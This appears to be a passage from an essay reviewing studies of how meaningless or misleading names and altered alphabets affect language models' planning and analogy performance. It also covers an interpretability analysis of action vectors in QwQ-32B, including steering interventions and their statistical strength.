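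Renaming hurts the performance of newer reasoning models far less than that of older models, at least when the new names are meaningless. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a delivery problem called Transport. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

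| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks in each version because it ignores what names mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that total on the renamed set. Scores for single domains are noisy. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and renaming may lower their scores even less.

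Some of this success could come from recognising a familiar puzzle behind the new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and the tile-painting domain Floortile from their structure alone, but never identified the other four domains. But recognition does not seem to explain why the overall loss was small, because the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97 instead of 104) and seven fewer in the four it did not (134 instead of 141).

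### Keeping the difficulty fixed

A fair comparison of names requires problems of equal difficulty. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measure a problem's structural difficulty by the length of its shortest plan. They also show that one can estimate this length well without solving the problem, using the long-established method of assuming that actions never make any fact false.

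In the example above, this simplification lets the hand take C off A and pick up B in the first round, because the hand still counts as empty after either action. In the second round, the hand can put B on A and also pick up A, which it can place on C in the third. The two goals become reachable in rounds 2 and 3, so the estimate is the sum of those numbers, 5, while the shortest real plan has six steps. Across three domains, the average rank correlation between such estimates and the true shortest lengths was 0.931, where 1 means identical rankings. The calculation does not use names, so renaming changes neither the estimate nor the true length.

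Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. They gave every version to Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, which solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

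With only 40 problems, the small rise at the end means little, and the size of the drop from 27 solved problems to 16 is uncertain. The direction of the drop is more reliable because the model was given the same problems each time. When the experimenters instead used separate sets of 40 ordinary and 40 renamed problems, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the renamed ones. They could not explain this reversal, but the difference is only two problems and could easily be due to chance or to differences between the sets.

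The model's replies could also contain at most 2,048 tokens, whereas QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 to solve a puzzle in Mystery Blocksworld. The drop was therefore measured in a model that had to answer fairly directly.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A model might do worse under new names for at least three reasons. It may have relied on the old names, for example by using its knowledge that one has to pick up a block before stacking it. It may be unable to ignore what the new names usually mean. Or it may understand the task but make mistakes in the extra step of looking up each definition. Replacing words with random strings removes the help of the old names without adding misleading associations, but the strings are rare and split into several tokens.

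Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B with 20 sets of names, which makes it possible to compare these explanations in one model.

| Names for "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the ordinary names | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
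| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Accuracy was 67 points lower with invented words such as "flixate" than with the ordinary names, even though invented words can hardly mislead the model. Most of the drop in Mystery Blocksworld can therefore be explained without interference from the usual meanings of words like "attack". The model lost the help of familiar names, had to consult the definitions more often, or both. Its chains of reasoning were more than four times as long with the misleading names as with the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on renamed tasks, sometimes until it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

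Interference could explain why the model did much worse with some real words than with invented ones. Action names from a single field, such as gardening or law, were among the hardest, and Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a coherent set of meanings is harder for the model to override. In one set, "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down, reversing their usual senses. But the model did just as badly on a set that uses "connect" and "disconnect" for stacking and unstacking, which fit fairly well, so direct contradiction is not the only problem.

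The 65% for random strings is also misleading because QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into the ordinary actions, and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of the disguised puzzle. They did not see it recognise the puzzle under the other names.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

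A dispute about analogies raises the same question of what a drop in performance means. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed college students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m".

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar material in its training data, so Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in their *Response* (2023), put a reordered alphabet in the prompt. It began with "x y l k w b f z" and later included "q a h v g". If "q a h v" changes to "q a h g", then "k w b f" should change to "k w b z", because z now follows f. A solver using the usual alphabet would answer "k w b g". The reordered alphabet resembles a set of misleading names, since every letter keeps its old associations but takes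 a new place. Other critics tried an alphabet of non-letter symbols, which is closer to a set of meaningless names.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people and three GPT models on problems using the ordinary alphabet, versions with two to 20 letters moved, and lists of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered ones, especially those made of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack the robustness of human analogy-making. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, because people did badly too.

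In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to critics' earlier results by arguing that the models' weakness was in counting. The critics' problems require finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do poorly. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without code, but about as well as people when it could write and run code to look up the positions. According to the paper's error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems that required moving one place along the alphabet and 30 of 60 that required moving two.

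Almost half of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a different but valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. On one type of problem that required moving two places, it failed in nine of ten cases. In all nine, it moved one place instead and had not used code to measure the interval, which supports the counting explanation.

However, the two versions differed in reasoning as well as in the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. A better control would have let both versions reason at length.

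Lewis and Mitchell also provide some evidence on the counting explanation. When they asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, the models usually answered correctly, so looking up a single neighbour was not the main difficulty. However, an analogy requires several lookups, and the solver must also work out that they are needed.

Lewis and Mitchell's experiments with grids of digits separate the effect of unfamiliar symbols from that of unfamiliar order. The solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid by finding the pattern in its rows and columns. GPT-4 scored 81.0% with digits and 79.2% when symbols replaced them. The symbols had no order, so Lewis and Mitchell left out problems in which the digits count up or down. Meaningless symbols therefore caused little trouble when the solver only had to see which symbols were the same.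 This fits the view that the altered alphabets were hard largely because of the lookups.

But moving the blank from the bottom right to a random place in the grid cut GPT-4's score to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. The digits were not renamed and GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so counting probably doesn't explain this failure. It suggests that the model depended on a familiar format. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests provide little evidence about how reasoning models would do.

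### Action vectors in QwQ-32B

Accuracy under new names doesn't show whether a model represents "attack" differently once it has learned what the word does in the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined this in QwQ-32B by extending the method that Park and colleagues had used for words on a grid. They calculated a vector for each action as follows.

1. Choose a point in the model's reasoning, such as the 7,000th token, and find every mention of the action's name in the preceding 100 tokens (an appendix gives 200).
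2. At one layer, average the activations for the tokens of the name and the token just before it, and then average over all mentions in a batch of 40 chains of reasoning.
3. Subtract the average of all four action vectors. This removes what the actions have in common and leaves what distinguishes, say, picking up from stacking.

If r(a) is the vector for action a after step 2, the centred vector is

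r̃(a) = r(a) − ¼[r(pick up) + r(put down) + r(stack) + r(unstack)],

where "pick up" stands for whichever name that action has. Averaging r̃(a) over all the sets of names gives a cross-naming vector. Features specific to a word such as "attack" should mostly cancel out, while anything due to the action's role should remain. The experimenters treated the facts, such as a block being clear, in the same way. They left out the random strings because the model had recognised the puzzle.

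The main measure of convergence was the cosine similarity between vectors for the same action under different names. It rose as the reasoning went on and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. At about that point, the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into sequences. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors grouped by action regardless of name at layer 40, but not at layer 10.

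Similarity to the cross-naming vectors for other actions became increasingly negative, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning to tell the actions apart. This is largely the same result, because the four cross-naming vectors add up to zero, so any vector's dot products with them also add up to zero. If its dot product with the matching action's vector rises, the sum of the other three must fall.

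The vectors in ordinary Blocksworld had almost no similarity to the cross-naming vectors at the start of the reasoning, and came to resemble them only as the model worked on the puzzle. The shared form is therefore unlikely to be just the everyday meaning of "pick up", which the ordinary vectors would have had from the start.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B, the base model from which QwQ-32B was trained, read the same chains of reasoning. Its vectors converged in nearly the same way, but slightly more slowly, even though it solved none of the disguised puzzles itself. Convergence thus doesn't require the ability to solve the puzzle, and may partly come from the text. Once a chain of reasoning uses "attack" and "illuminate" in the same way, the words around them are similar too, and a model that mixes information from neighbouring tokens would give them similar vectors, much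 as in the graph-tracing experiments.

### Changing the action vectors

To test whether the vectors affect the model's answers, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful attempts and added them early in the reasoning on new puzzles. Wherever the model mentioned an action or fact between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation h at one layer with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the late vector, and rescaled the result to the original length. The table gives the average change in accuracy across 14 sets of names, with about 100 puzzles each. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a gain if the intervention had no effect on average.

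| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Cross-naming vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 points (p = 0.042) | +1.79 points (p = 0.044) |
| 30 | +0.64 (p = 0.313) | +1.36 (p = 0.139) |
| 40 | +0.57 (p = 0.274) | +1.43 (p = 0.021) |
| 50 | +0.36 (p = 0.365) | +0.93 (p = 0.075) |

Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by 0.36 points at layer 20. The cross-naming vectors raised accuracy by 11 points for the set of names that includes "attack", but that was at the best of four layers and for one of the most responsive sets.

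The average gains are weak evidence. The tests were only for improvements, and the paper mentions no correction for running several of them. With a standard correction for the eight results in the table, none would be significant. The cross-naming vectors are also averages that include the names they were tested on. Leaving those names out would show more clearly whether a vector learned under some names helps under others.

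In one control, each action received the vector of a different action. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors represent particular actions. But from layer 30 on, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones from the same names, so gains there may not depend on which action a vector represents. In early layers, even random vectors improved accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the random vectors disrupted the words' usual meanings, which would be direct evidence that misleading names interfere.

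The opposite intervention gave somewhat stronger results. Subtracting an action's own vector at layers 10 to 30, between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting another action's vector (standard error 1.06). Stopping at layer 20 gave a difference of 2.3 points (standard error 0.99). The vectors therefore seem to contain something that helps the model solve the puzzle.

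In a final test, the experimenters replaced the activations for the action and fact names with vectors built from averages across namings, which removed anything specific to the current names at those positions. Accuracy was higher when each action received its own average than when the averages were shuffled. But the model remained reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector, presumably because it could still identify the actions from the surrounding text or from mentions outside the edited stretch.

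QwQ-32B solved only about a third of the puzzles with renamed actions such as "attack". That score alone would be consistent with a model that never moves beyond the words' usual meanings and sometimes succeeds by trial and error, but the convergence shows that QwQ-32B's activations come to reflect what the actions do in the puzzle. The convergence doesn't explain why most attempts still fail, because the base model's vectors converge as well. The interventions' effects, two or three points on average, are also far too small to account for the 61-point gap between the ordinary and the disguised puzzle.
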